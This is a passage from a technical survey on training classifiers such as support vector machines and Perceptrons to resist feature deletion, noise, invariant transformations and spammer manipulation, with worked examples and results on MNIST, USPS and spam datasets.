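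According to the same chapter, the adversary may be too strong for some problems. If no features are deleted, or if the training set is large enough to prevent overfitting on its own, protection against deletions can reduce accuracy. The researchers therefore included K = 0, which gives the ordinary support vector machine, among the values they tried on held-out data.

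## Training with unequal features, and a faster online method

FDROP limits the number of features an adversary can delete. Dekel and colleagues instead assign each feature j a value vⱼ ≥ 0 and limit the total value of the deleted features to N. They developed a linear program and a modified Perceptron for training a linear classifier against this adversary. The Perceptron processes one example at a time and needs far less memory than the linear program.

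### A required margin that grows with the surviving features

Let V be the total value of all the features and V(J) the value of the set J that survives. Since the adversary can remove at most N, V(J) is never below P = V − N. The training problem is

minimize over w, b, ξ: (1/m) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to

- yᵢ(b + Σⱼ in J wⱼxᵢⱼ) ≥ V(J)/P − ξᵢ for every example i and every set J with V(J) ≥ P
- ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i
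- |wⱼ| ≤ C for every feature j

Here C is a cap on the weights, not the trade-off constant of the support vector machine. If a permitted removal makes the classifier misclassify example i, then ξᵢ is at least 1. The objective is therefore at least the share of training examples on which the adversary can force an error.

The required margin is 1 when the adversary uses its whole budget, as in the ordinary hinge loss, and rises when more features survive. The table shows this for the four-feature message with weights (2, 1, 1, −0.5), values (3, 1, 1, 1) and N = 2, so that P = 4 and the first feature exceeds the adversary's budget.

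| Removed | Value left | Required margin | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Second feature | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Second and third features | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |

Dekel and colleagues acknowledged that a true adversary would always do the greatest possible damage. They wanted the classifier to be more confident when it loses less. They considered this natural when many features carry overlapping information, which the method needs anyway.

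With equal values and no bias, an example that keeps a margin of 1 after every removal of N features also meets the rising requirement. Any P surviving features contribute at least 1 in total, so the average contribution in any larger set is at least 1/P per feature, as the constraint requires.

Unequal feature values make a difference. Suppose the first feature in the table contributed 1 to the margin and the others contributed nothing. The adversary could not push the margin below 1, but the intact message's margin would be 0.5 below its requirement. To close this gap, training must either raise the first weight, which the cap limits, or use the other features too.

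### From exponentially many constraints to about m × n

The program has a separate constraint for every surviving set, but as in FDROP, duality gives a smaller one. Each surviving feature adds yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ − vⱼ/P to the difference between the actual and the required margin, and the adversary looks for the surviving set with the lowest total. Letting features survive in part turns this search into a linear program, and replacing it with its dual gives

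minimize over w, b, ξ, λ, α: (1/m) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject, for every example i and feature j, to

- Pλᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ + yᵢb ≥ −ξᵢ
- yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ − vⱼ/P ≥ λᵢvⱼ − αᵢⱼ
- αᵢⱼ, λᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0, and |wⱼ| ≤ C

The variable λᵢ works like the threshold zᵢ in FDROP, except that it is a price per unit of feature value.

If every value is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number, an optimal solution of the small program is also optimal for the large one. With other values, the small program can overstate the adversary's strength because it allows partial deletions. For example, with values (3, 1, 1, 1) and N = 3, P is 3. Removing the second and third features leaves a margin of 1.5 against a requirement of 1.33, and no other permitted removal does more harm, so the true loss is zero. In the small program, the adversary can also use its last unit to delete a third of the first feature. This lowers the margin to 0.83 and the requirement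 to 1, for a loss of 0.17.

The small program therefore never understates the loss. Dekel and colleagues prove that the optimal values of the two programs differ by at most C when the inputs have a norm of at most 1. If hundreds of features share the work and C is 0.01, the difference is negligible. If C is 1 or more, the bound says little, because a classifier with all weights at zero has a loss of only V/P. (The 2008 conference version, by Dekel and colleagues, has a separate margin parameter γ and a gap of C/γ. Only the ratio C/γ affects the solution, so the journal version drops γ.)

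### The weight cap and the error on new examples

A cap on every weight is a suitable defense against an attack on a few features, for the same reason as a penalty on the largest weight, and it keeps the problem linear. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) later described a similar restriction in Sec-SVM, a support vector machine with a lower and an upper limit on each weight.

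The cap also simplifies the proof that performance carries over to new examples. Let the adversarial error be the probability that some permitted removal makes the classifier misclassify a new example. Choose a number κ > 0, and let L be the share of training examples for which some permitted removal leaves a margin below κV(J)/P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training sample, every classifier within the cap satisfies

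adversarial error ≤ L + √(2Lβ/(m − 1)) + 2β/(m − 1)

where

β = ln(m/δ) + Σⱼ ln max(4PC/(κvⱼ), 1)

The adversarial error on new examples is at most the share of training examples that lack a safe margin, plus a term that shrinks with more training examples and grows with more features. The theorem assumes that there is no bias term, that feature values lie between −1 and 1, and that every vⱼ is positive.

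The proof uses a box around the trained weights in which weight j can move by up to κvⱼ/(2P). Any such move changes the margin of a surviving set J by at most κV(J)/(2P), so an example with a safe margin remains correctly classified throughout the box. The sum in β measures how small the box is relative to the cube of all permitted weights. Dekel and colleagues find that a cap on the largest weight is the most natural regularization for this argument, and they count that as theoretical support for using one.

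The bound is loose at the scale of the experiments. MNIST has about 14,000 images for one pair of digits. With that many training examples, 784 features of value 1, N = 50, C = 0.01, κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on adversarial error is 38 percent even if every training example has a safe margin. Lowering it to 5 percent takes about 107,000 examples. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2018) uses a broader model that covers corrupted as well as missing features, and nonlinear as well as linear classifiers.

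### Features replaced by random noise

A greasy finger on a fingerprint scanner leaves a smudge that distorts the features beneath it instead of setting them to zero. To cover such cases, Dekel and colleagues consider an adversary who chooses up to N features to corrupt but does not control their new values, which are random, between −1 and 1, with mean zero.

No weight exceeds C, so each noisy feature can move the score by at most C. If the noise is independent across features, much of it cancels. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded quantities, shows that the noise lowers the margin by

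γ = C√(2N ln(1/ε))

or more with probability at most ε. A classifier whose surviving features alone supply a margin above γ is therefore right with probability at least 1 − ε. For 100 noisy features and ε = 0.01, γ is about 30C. An adversary who could also choose the values, as in the model of Mesterharm and colleagues, could take 100C. (The 2008 version asks for only half this margin. For features that range from −1 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a failure probability of up to 32 percent instead of 1 percent.)

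Redundancy helps because the useful part of the score grows faster than the noise as features are added. If 100 of 784 features are noisy, the other 684 must each contribute about 0.044C on average. With ten times as many features and the same share of noise, the average falls to 0.014C. Dekel and colleagues conclude that, with enough redundant features, the method can withstand noise in almost any fixed share of them. The condition is hard to meet with few features. If 2 of 10 are noisy, the other eight must contribute, on average, more than half the maximum the cap allows.

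### A Perceptron with hidden features and clipped weights

The Perceptron, which Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, goes through the training examples one by one and adjusts its weights after each mistake. Dekel and colleagues changed it in three ways. An adversary hides features from every example, the algorithm keeps all weights within the cap, and the final classifier is an average. Starting from zero weights, the algorithm does the following for each example:

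1. Find the permitted removal that causes the greatest loss, using the same growing margin requirement as the linear program.
2. If that loss is zero, leave the weights alone.
3. Otherwise, add τyᵢxᵢⱼ to the weight of each visible feature and τyᵢ to the bias, then clip any value outside the range from −C to C.

The step size is τ = C√((n + 1)/(2m)). After one pass, the algorithm averages all the weight vectors from that pass.

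For example, suppose that C = 1, τ = 0.2 and the adversary may hide one of four equally valued features. The current weights are (0.9, 0.4, 0.3, −0.1) with no bias, and the next message is (1, 1, 1, 1) with label +1. Hiding the first feature leaves a margin of 0.6 where 1 is required, so the loss is 0.4. The update raises the other three weights to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and the bias to 0.2. Hiding the first feature now leaves a margin of 1.4. The first weight stays at 0.9 because the update leaves out the hidden feature. An ordinary Perceptron update would have increased that weight too.

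Sorting finds the most damaging set of features to remove when all features have equal value. When their values differ, finding that set is a knapsack problem, which the analysis assumes has been solved.

For inputs whose absolute feature values add up to at most 1, Dekel and colleagues prove that the average loss during the pass exceeds that of the best fixed classifier within the cap by at most

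C√(2(n + 1)/m)

Clipping does no harm because it never moves the weights further from those of any classifier inside the cube. The averaged classifier has a similar guarantee on new examples because, with a convex loss, its loss is never more than the average loss of the classifiers being averaged. With 784 features and 14,000 examples, the extra term is 0.33C, and inputs scaled this way need C to be at least 1 for both classes to reach a margin of 1. The guarantee is therefore weak at this sample size, but it improves with more examples.

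Doing nearly as well as the best fixed classifier is also of little use if every fixed classifier does badly. Rostamizadeh, Agarwal and Bartlett (2011), in *Learning with Missing Features*, give an example in which one feature predicts the label perfectly and another is right 80 percent of the time. Under squared error, no single set of weights does well both when the perfect feature is present and when it is missing. They therefore let the weights depend on which features are present. Allowing arbitrary dependence makes learning exponentially harder as the number of features grows, so they restrict it, for instance to weights that change linearly with the pattern of missing features.

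For classification, the example is less damaging. If both features take the values −1 and 1, then with weights of 1.1 and 1 the perfect feature determines the prediction when it is present, and the other feature determines it otherwise. Changing the weights also requires knowing which features are missing, and a spam filter cannot distinguish a word the spammer left out from one the spammer never meant to use.

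### Time and memory

The linear program has one variable αᵢⱼ for each feature of each example, or about 11 million for the 14,000 images of a pair of MNIST digits. For the 2008 paper, Dekel and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and had to split the training data into chunks, train on each and average the resulting weights.

The journal version replaces this with an interior-point solver built for the problem. Only the weights and the bias link one example's variables to another's, so the solver can eliminate each example's variables separately, leaving a system of n + 1 equations. The equations for each example also have a simple pattern, which further reduces the computation.

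| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Interior point, eliminating example by example | O(mn³) per iteration | O(mn²) |
| Interior point, also using the pattern within each example | O(mn²) per iteration | O(mn) |
| Clipped Perceptron, equal values | O(mn log n) for one pass with sorting | O(n) |

For 784 features, the paper's operation counts imply that the added refinement reduces the computation per iteration by a factor of about 76. Dekel and colleagues considered 100 iterations enough for most problems, so they put the solver's total computation in practice at O(mn²), but it still needed a server with 16 GB of memory for MNIST. The Perceptron's memory use does not depend on the number of examples. They judged the Perceptron more practical than the solver, partly because it is simpler to program.

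van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, later criticized worst-case training in general as complex, expensive and aimed at situations that rarely occur. They minimized the average loss over random deletions instead, at a cost proportional to the number of examples. The criticism about cost applies to the linear program, but hardly to a single pass of the Perceptron.

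### Tests against a greedy adversary

The first experiment reproduces the danger of relying on one perfect feature. Dekel and colleagues generated 1,000 examples with 20 features, flipped each label with probability 0.2 and then added two features that copied the final label. They gave each copy a value of 10 and every other feature a value of 1. With N = 20, the adversary could delete both copies.

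With one copy removed from the test set, neither the support vector machine nor the linear program made any errors. With both copies removed, the support vector machine was wrong 47.7 percent of the time, close to guessing, and the linear program was wrong 22 percent of the time. The lowest possible error is about 20 percent, because the 20 remaining features cannot predict the flipped labels. The linear program was given information about which features were valuable and how many it might lose, so the experiment tested the mechanism under ideal conditions.

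In another synthetic test, the team derived 40 features from 3 underlying ones, so that any three of the 40 could separate the classes before noise was added. The linear program was considerably more robust than the support vector machine. It performed as well as a stochastic-gradient version of FDROP when features were deleted, and better when noise replaced them.

The main experiments used four public datasets. For each test example, a simulated adversary ranked the features by the margin they contributed per unit of value and removed them in that order, skipping any that would exceed the remaining budget. It replaced each removed feature with either zero or normally distributed noise with that feature's mean and variance. The team averaged the results over ten splits into training and test data and, for the digits, also over all 45 pairs of digits.

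| Dataset | Features | Features deleted | Features replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (569 examples) | 10 | All robust methods tie and beat the support vector machine | No clear difference between any methods |
| Spambase (4,601) | 57 | Both new methods tie with FDROP and beat the support vector machine | Same |
| USPS digits (9,298) | 256 | Both new methods beat FDROP and the support vector machine | Same |
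| MNIST digits (70,000) | 784 | Both new methods beat FDROP and the support vector machine | Same |

The linear program and the Perceptron are both new methods, and the linear program tended to be more accurate against deletion while the Perceptron tended to be more accurate against noise. Dekel and colleagues attribute the pattern across datasets to feature redundancy, which is greater in images than in ten measurements of cell nuclei.

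The greedy adversary does not always do the most damage. Suppose N is 3, a feature of value 3 contributes 2.4 to the margin, and a feature of value 1 contributes 1. The adversary deletes the feature of value 1 first, which leaves too little of its budget to delete the other. It therefore removes 1 from the margin instead of the possible 2.4. The measured errors may understate those that a better search would cause.

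### What the feature values assume

The team set each feature's value using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. For each feature, they found the threshold that gave the highest mutual information with the label and used that mutual information as the value, scaled so that the values averaged 1. The values were nearly equal on Spambase but not on MNIST, where the team ruled out equal values because every classifier failed under them.

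These values make the most informative pixels the hardest to remove. If half the pixels carried no information, the rest would have an average value of 2, and a budget of 50 would be enough to delete about 25 of them. The MNIST results therefore show robustness to an adversary that must use the most budget to delete the pixels whose loss would do the most damage. Dekel and colleagues justify this by supposing that a designer could put more fault-tolerant sensors behind the important pixels. This is reasonable for a camera built that way, but an ordinary camera is as likely to lose a central pixel as a corner one.

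The values also complicate the comparison with FDROP. The test adversary used the same values as the new methods, while FDROP had trained against an adversary who could delete every feature equally easily. On Spambase, where the values were nearly equal, the methods tied. Part of the advantage on MNIST may therefore come from knowing the values the adversary used rather than from redundancy or the weight cap. An experiment in the 2008 paper partly avoids this problem. Dekel and colleagues trained on 50 examples from Spambase or from the MNIST digits 4 and 7, then deleted nonzero features at random, whatever their value. The linear program also clearly outperformed FDROP's published results there, though only against random deletion.

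In some settings, the most informative features are the most likely to change. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021), Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues trained some neural networks against an adversary that could change a feature more if it was more strongly correlated with the label. These networks withstood attacks on malware detection, credit scoring and spam detection better than networks trained with equal limits on every feature and about the same average amount of change. For Windows malware, the team's best-case benchmark was a network trained only on changes to the features that real padding attacks affect, which requires knowledge of the attacks as well as the labels.

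It would be more realistic to base each feature's value on what it costs the attacker to change it. In a spam filter, "hurricane" would then have a low value however informative it is, because a spammer can replace it in seconds, while the link the spammer is sending the message to deliver would have a high one. But the defender has to estimate these costs. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) builds attacks and defences on such costs, and lists other things the defender must estimate, including the attacker's budget and the gain from each successful attack.

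## Training against any change that leaves the label the same

A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after it moves two pixels to the left, and a message is still spam after the sender respells "Viagra" as "V1agra". Training against deletions does not cover either change, because shifting a stroke darkens some pixels as it lightens others, and respelling a word replaces one word feature with another. Changes that leave the label the same are called invariances. Teo and colleagues developed a training loss for any set of invariances, with FDROP as a special case. The loss requires only that a program can find the most damaging change for a given example and classifier.

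### The invariance loss

With more than two classes, a classifier can give each label y′ its own score f(x, y′) and predict the label with the highest score. Let S be the set of permitted transformations, s(x) a transformed input, and Δ(y, y′, s) the cost of predicting y′ when the true label is y. The cost is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one. The loss of an example is

max over s in S and all labels y′ of Γ(y, y′) × (f(s(x), y′) − f(s(x), y)) + Δ(y, y′, s)

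The difference in brackets is how far the score of label y′ exceeds that of the true label. The nonnegative factor Γ can make some confusions count more than others. Γ is 1 in both of the paper's experiments.

Suppose an image of a 6 gets a score of 2.5 for "6" and 1.2 for "0", its closest rival. After a rotation of 10 degrees, the scores are 2.1 and 1.6. For the upright image, the rival label gives 1 + 1.2 − 2.5 = −0.3. The true label always gives 0, which is larger, so there is no loss. For the rotated image, the rival label gives 1 + 1.6 − 2.1 = 0.5. If S contains only these two versions, the loss of the example is 0.5.

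With two classes, setting f(x, y) to y·f(x)/2 turns the formula into the worst-case hinge loss, max over s of max(0, 1 − y·f(s(x))).

The cost may also depend on the transformation. Teo and colleagues suggest a small cost for errors on badly over-exposed photographs, which are almost impossible to label. A small cost reduces the lead that the true label needs, but it does not limit the loss when a wrong label is far ahead. If the cost is 0.1 and a wrong label leads by 2, the loss is 2.1, so an unreadable image can still dominate training. Letting Γ shrink for extreme transformations, as well as the cost, would reduce that loss, and the two proofs below would still hold.

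### Why the loss is convex and bounds the worst-case cost

For a fixed transformation and label, the expression inside the maximum is a linear function of the classifier's weights plus a constant. The loss is the maximum of these functions, so it is convex for the same reason as the worst-case hinge loss.

The transformations can be nonlinear, discrete or infinite in number, because the solver varies the weights, not the input. However, the scores must be linear in the weights, which is true of linear and kernel classifiers but not of neural networks that also learn their features. In *Convex Representation Learning for Generalized Invariance in Semi-Inner-Product Space*, Ma, Ganapathiraman and colleagues (2020) list this loss as one way to build invariances into learned representations, and note that for most structures such penalties make the problem nonconvex.

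The loss is also never lower than the worst-case cost. Let s\* be the transformation with the highest cost and y\* the label that the classifier predicts for s\*(x). Since y\* has the highest score, its lead over the true label is at least 0. The loss is at least Γ times this lead plus Δ(y, y\*, s\*), and therefore at least Δ(y, y\*, s\*). If every error has a cost of 1, the total loss is at least the number of training examples that the classifier gets wrong under some permitted transformation.

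### Column generation

Training minimizes the average loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the regularization. The user supplies a routine that takes an example and the current classifier and returns the transformation and label with the highest loss. If the list of transformations is short, the routine can try them all. If it misses the worst one, training may stop too early, and the bound covers only the transformations the routine can find.

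The dual problem has one coefficient for every combination of example, label and transformation. For 500 images, 10 labels and 21 versions of each image, that makes 105,000 coefficients. If an angle can vary continuously, there are infinitely many. Column generation avoids this by working with a short list of constraints for each example:

1. Start with zero weights and empty lists.
2. For the next example, call the routine to find the worst transformation and label.
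3. If their loss exceeds the highest loss on that example's list (or zero, if the list is empty) by more than a tolerance ε, add them to the list and solve the training problem again with the listed constraints only.
4. Stop when a full pass through the examples adds nothing.

For instance, suppose a linear classifier without a bias has one positive training example, which can move anywhere on the line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and that C = 1 in the usual support vector machine objective. With zero weights, every point on the segment has a loss of 1, so the routine might return (2, 0). Solving with the constraint for that point gives the weights (0.5, 0). The worst point is now (0, 2), which has a margin of 0. Adding its constraint gives the weights (0.5, 0.5), for which every point on the segment has a margin of 1, so two constraints are enough to cover the infinitely many points.

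Teo and colleagues treat each pair of a transformation and a label as a single, larger label. This lets them apply an existing convergence proof for structural support vector machines, which shows that the method reaches precision ε in O(1/ε²) time. They say the rate can be improved to O(1/ε) but don't give the details. Making ε ten times smaller may take a hundred times as long at the slower rate and ten times as long at the faster one.

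### Subgradient steps and bundle methods

The other solver they describe adapts Pegasos, a stochastic subgradient method for support vector machines. It takes one example at a time, finds the worst transformation for the current weights and moves the weights to reduce the loss there. For a two-class linear classifier, step t is

w ← (1 − 1/t)w + y·s\*(x)/(λt)

if the worst-case margin is below 1. Otherwise the step only shrinks the weights. If the length of w then exceeds √(2/λ), the algorithm scales w back to that length. This cannot exclude the optimum, because zero weights already achieve an objective of 1 and longer weights would have a penalty above 1.

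Over T steps, the average objective exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most

R²(1 + ln T)/(2λT)

where R limits the size of the loss's gradient. For R = 1 and λ = 0.01, the excess is at most 0.051 after 10,000 steps and 0.006 after 100,000.

This bound uses each example's loss under the weights the algorithm has when it reaches that example. The paper's theorem extends the bound to the average of all the weight vectors, but this does not follow from convexity alone when the algorithm visits the examples in a fixed order. If the algorithm draws the examples at random, the extension holds in expectation.

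Teo and colleagues used column generation and a bundle method called BMRM in their experiments, not the stochastic method. Globerson and his co-authors explain how BMRM works in the *Dataset Shift* volume edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues. At the current weights, BMRM computes the total worst-case loss and its slope. These define a plane that never lies above the loss, because the loss is convex. BMRM then minimizes the regularizer plus the highest of the planes found so far, which is a small quadratic program, and repeats at the new weights.

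The minimum of the small program is a lower bound on the true optimum, and the objective at any weights is an upper bound, so training can stop once the gap between them is small enough. BMRM needs O(1/ε) iterations, and in practice at most a few hundred were enough. Memory and time per iteration grow only linearly with the size of the data.

### Virtual support vectors

A simpler way to teach an invariance is to add transformed copies of the training examples, called virtual examples. This works with any learning method but makes the training set larger. Burges and Schölkopf, in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, trained an ordinary support vector machine, transformed only its support vectors (the examples that determine the boundary), and trained a second machine on the results. Retraining the first machine without the other examples would give the same solution,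 which suggests that transformed copies of those examples matter less too.

On the MNIST digits, with 60,000 training images and shifts of one pixel in four directions, the method cut the test error from 1.4 to 1.0 percent. It also doubled the training time and increased the total number of support vectors across the ten digit classifiers from 19,523 to 44,444. Each prediction compares the new image with the support vectors, so prediction took about twice as long. Burges and Schölkopf then approximated these larger classifiers with about one-fiftieth as many vectors. The approximation was 22 times as fast as the classifiers trained without the shifts and had an error of 1.1 percent.

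Virtual support vectors can represent any transformation that a program can apply, such as mirroring an image or editing a word. However, the user must choose a finite list of them in advance, and the list grows quickly when transformations combine. Three settings for each of five transformations give 243 versions of each image. The method can also miss an image that is far from the boundary in its original form but crosses it when transformed, because the first machine does not select that image as a support vector.

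Teo and colleagues point out that it is unclear what objective the two-step method optimizes. The second machine adds up the losses of all the copies, whereas the invariance loss uses only the largest loss among the copies of each example. If three copies of an example have losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the sum is 0.7 and the invariance loss is 0.5. Ma and colleagues consider the maximum more sensible than the sum when there are very many invariances.

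Loosli, Canu and Bottou showed in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines using Selective Sampling* that the direct approach can work even with a large number of examples. They used an online method that selects which examples to train on, and trained a support vector machine on a digit recognition problem with 8 million examples on a single processor.

### Semidefinite programming for continuous transformations

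As an image rotates, its pixel values trace a curve through the input space. Graepel and Herbrich, in *Invariant Pattern Recognition by Semidefinite Programming Machines*, trained linear classifiers on whole curves instead of a few points on each. They approximated each curve by a polynomial in the angle θ, usually with terms up to θ². The margin of the rotated image is then also a polynomial,

m(θ) = m₀ + m₁θ + m₂θ²

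where m₀, m₁ and m₂ are linear in the weights. The classifier must keep m(θ) at 1 or more for every θ. For a quadratic, this is true exactly when m₀ ≥ 1, m₂ ≥ 0 and

4(m₀ − 1)m₂ ≥ m₁²

These three conditions hold exactly when a 2-by-2 matrix is positive semidefinite. For example, the margin 1.5 + 2θ + θ² is safe at θ = 0 but falls to 0.5 at θ = −1. The third condition fails here, since 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2 is less than 2² = 4.

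Polynomials of higher even degree need larger matrices. Limiting the angle to a range, such as 20 degrees either way, also requires larger matrices because it doubles the polynomial's degree. After training, the solution gives the angle at which each support vector's curve comes closest to the boundary. Graepel and Herbrich call the points at these angles "truly virtual" support vectors because nobody had to supply them.

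They tested the method on all 45 pairs of USPS digits, with 256 pixels per image and 50 training sets of 20 images for each pair. It clearly outperformed an ordinary support vector machine. It did slightly better than virtual support vectors rotated by 10 degrees in each direction, but they noted that the virtual method's preselection of support vectors could explain the difference.

The method assumes that a linear classifier can separate the training curves, and its guarantee covers only the polynomial approximation, not the true rotation. With more than one transformation parameter, the matrix condition is sufficient but no longer necessary, so it can reject good classifiers. With kernels, computing a single entry of the kernel matrix takes O(n⁴) operations for quadratic curves in n features, or about 4 billion for a USPS image. The method does not apply to discrete edits such as respellings,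 because they have no derivative.

For the same quadratic curves, the invariance loss is simple to compute. Over a limited range of angles, the lowest margin occurs either at one end of the range or at the quadratic's turning point, so computing the loss requires comparing at most three angles. Teo and colleagues expected their approach to be considerably faster than standard semidefinite solvers but did not report a timing comparison. They also note that their approach replaces the cone program for ellipsoids with an unconstrained convex problem.

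In *Semidefinite Programming by Perceptron Learning*, Graepel, Herbrich and colleagues (2003) had avoided standard solvers in another way. They treated a semidefinite program as a linear program with infinitely many constraints and solved it with a modified Perceptron algorithm.

### Digits from small training sets

Teo and colleagues tested the invariance loss on MNIST with 20 transformations: 12 shifts of one or two pixels, two rotations (10 degrees either way), two changes of scale and four shears, which slant the image. They trained on 10 to 50 images per digit, because knowing the invariances matters most when data are scarce, and evaluated the classifiers on the standard test set. All the classifiers used a radial basis function kernel, which measures the similarity of two images by the distance between them.

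The comparison included an ordinary support vector machine and one trained on every transformed copy of every image, which increased the training set from 500 images to 10,500 when there were 50 images per digit. Both methods that used the invariances were significantly more accurate than the ordinary machine. The invariance loss needed more support vectors than the ordinary machine but about half as many as training on all the copies, so it needed roughly half as much computation per prediction as the latter.

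The experiment did not include Burges and Schölkopf's two-step method, which transforms only support vectors, and the saving would probably be smaller compared with that method. The test images were ordinary digits, so the gain in accuracy shows better learning from few examples, not resistance to someone who picks the most damaging shift or rotation.

### FSCALE and the spam test

For spam, the team used FSCALE, with its limits l and u on the scaling of up to K word counts. The margin is linear in each factor, so the worst factor for a changed word is always l or u. The search for the worst K changes goes as follows:

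1. Compute each word's contribution to the margin, y·wⱼxⱼ, and sort the words from the lowest contribution to the highest.
2. Compute how much the margin would fall if the lowest contribution grew by the factor u, and how much it would fall if the highest shrank by the factor l.
3. Make whichever change lowers the margin more, and remove that word from the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until K words are gone.

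In the four-feature example, the contributions in ascending order are −0.5, 1, 1 and 2. With K = 2, l = 0.5 and u = 8, inflating the lowest contribution reduces the margin by 3.5 and shrinking the highest reduces it by 1, so the search inflates the fourth feature first. The lowest remaining contribution is 1, and inflating it would raise the margin by 7, so the search then shrinks the first feature. The two changes reduce the margin from 3.5 to −1.

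No other pair of changes does more harm, because the most damaging inflation is always at the low end of the list and the most damaging reduction at the high end. Sorting d features takes O(d log d) time, and the K comparisons add little to that. Words that are absent from a message contribute nothing, so a program can leave them out of the sort.

The emails came from the ECML 2006 Discovery Challenge, and the 2008 chapter tested FDROP on the same ones. The team again chose all the settings on a separate tuning set. The table gives averages over three subsets of the test emails.

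| Training loss | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge loss | 74.75% | 83.63% | λ = 0.005 |
| FDROP | 81.73% | 87.79% | λ = 0.1, K = 14 |
| FSCALE | 83.71% | 89.14% | λ = 0.01, K = 10, l = 0.5, u = 8 |

FSCALE made about 35 percent fewer errors than the ordinary hinge loss. Teo and colleagues checked the improvement with McNemar's test, which uses only the emails that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two classifiers were equally good, each should be right on about half of these emails. The p-value was below 10⁻³² for a difference between the hinge loss and the two robust methods.

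The p-value was calculated as if the emails were independent, although they came from only three inboxes, so it is a poor guide to how much the result would vary with other people's mail. The reported test also did not compare FSCALE with FDROP. They differed by 2 percentage points (about 150 of the 7,500 test emails), which is less than the effect of preparing the data differently. FDROP's accuracy was almost 5 points higher in the 2008 chapter, which recorded only whether each word was present and scaled each email to unit length. These results are therefore good evidence for training against changed word counts, but much weaker evidence that allowing inflation improves on deletion alone.

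### Declaring an invariance that does not hold

Most invariances hold only near the original input. Teo and colleagues give the example of a 6, which turns into a 9 if it rotates too far. Suppose the permitted set includes half-turns, and the training set contains a 6 that becomes identical to one of the 9s when turned upside down. Let z be the image they share. With a cost of 1 for an error, the losses of the two examples satisfy

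- loss of the 6 ≥ 1 + f(z, 9) − f(z, 6)
- loss of the 9 ≥ 1 + f(z, 6) − f(z, 9)

The scores cancel, so the two losses add up to at least 2 for every classifier. A classifier that gives every label a score of 0 also has a total loss of 2, so learning to tell these two images apart cannot reduce their total loss any further. The problem is still convex, and the solver returns a proven optimum without warning. A training loss that stays high for one pair of classes, however weak the regularization, can be a sign of this mistake.

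Individually harmless changes can also combine into a harmful one. In the paper's other example, a substitution and an insertion turn "Viagra" into "diagram". If the permitted set allows both edits at once, the filter must still classify a message as spam when "diagram" replaces its most suspicious word. Training may then make "diagram" count towards spam, so that legitimate mail about engineering is more likely to be blocked. Allowing only one edit per word avoids this error but leaves the filter without a guarantee against spammers who make two.

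The digit experiment involved a similar choice. It applied its 20 transformations one at a time, so training did not cover digits that were both shifted and rotated. Combining up to one shift, one rotation, one change of scale and one shear would give 585 versions of each image, including the original, and some might no longer be readable.

Training a filter to ignore a change can also reduce its accuracy even when the change never alters the true label. Changing the capitalization of a spam message does not make it legitimate, and Teo and colleagues list such changes among those a filter might ignore. But if spammers often write in capitals and other people seldom do, capitals are useful evidence. A filter trained to withstand any change of capitalization cannot use that evidence, so it will be less accurate on spam whose senders did not try to hide their use of capitals.

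## Training against inserted features and one-sided manipulation

A spammer can paste harmless words below an advertisement, and a malware author can request permissions that the app never uses. These additions are easy to make, but removing the advertisement or the malicious code would defeat the purpose. People who write legitimate mail have no reason to disguise it, so only one class changes. FSCALE does not cover such additions because it only rescales features that are already present.

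### The free-range and restrained models

*Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) proposed two models in which the adversary changes only malicious examples, which are labeled +1.

In the free-range model, feature j has a lowest and a highest plausible value, minⱼ and maxⱼ. The adversary may move the feature by up to a share C_f of the distance to either end:

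C_f(minⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ δⱼ ≤ C_f(maxⱼ − xⱼ)

With C_f = 0 nothing can change, and with C_f = 1 the feature can take any value in its range.

In the restrained model, the adversary has an innocent target t, such as the average legitimate message, and can move each feature only towards it. The largest permitted share of the distance is

pⱼ = C_ξ(1 − C_δ|tⱼ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |tⱼ|))

where C_ξ and C_δ lie between 0 and 1. C_ξ is a flat discount on all movement. C_δ reduces the share further for features that are far from their targets, on the reasoning that a heavily altered message is worth less to the spammer.

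Suppose the four features of the spam message (1, 1, 1, 1) are word counts that can range from 0 to 5, and the target is (0, 0, 1, 3). The weights are again (2, 1, 1, −0.5), and C_ξ is 1.

| Model | Message after the worst change | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| No change | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3.5 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 3) | 0.5 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 2.5) | 1.25 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 1 | (1, 1, 1, 2) | 3.0 |

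In the last row, the first two words cannot change. When the target is zero, the fraction in the formula equals 1, so C_δ = 1 allows no change. The same is true when the word is absent and the target is positive, so the restrained model covers inserted words only if C_δ is below 1.

### The convex program

Both models limit how far each feature can fall and how far it can rise. Let dᵢⱼ be the most that feature j of malicious example i can fall, and rᵢⱼ the most it can rise. The adversary lowers features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Splitting each weight into a positive part uⱼ and a negative part vⱼ makes the resulting drop in the margin linear, and training becomes a quadratic program:

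minimize over w, b, ξ, u, v: ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to

- w·xᵢ + b ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + Σⱼ (uⱼdᵢⱼ + vⱼrᵢⱼ) for every malicious example i
- −(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for every legitimate example i
- wⱼ = uⱼ − vⱼ and uⱼ, vⱼ ≥ 0 for every feature j
- ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i

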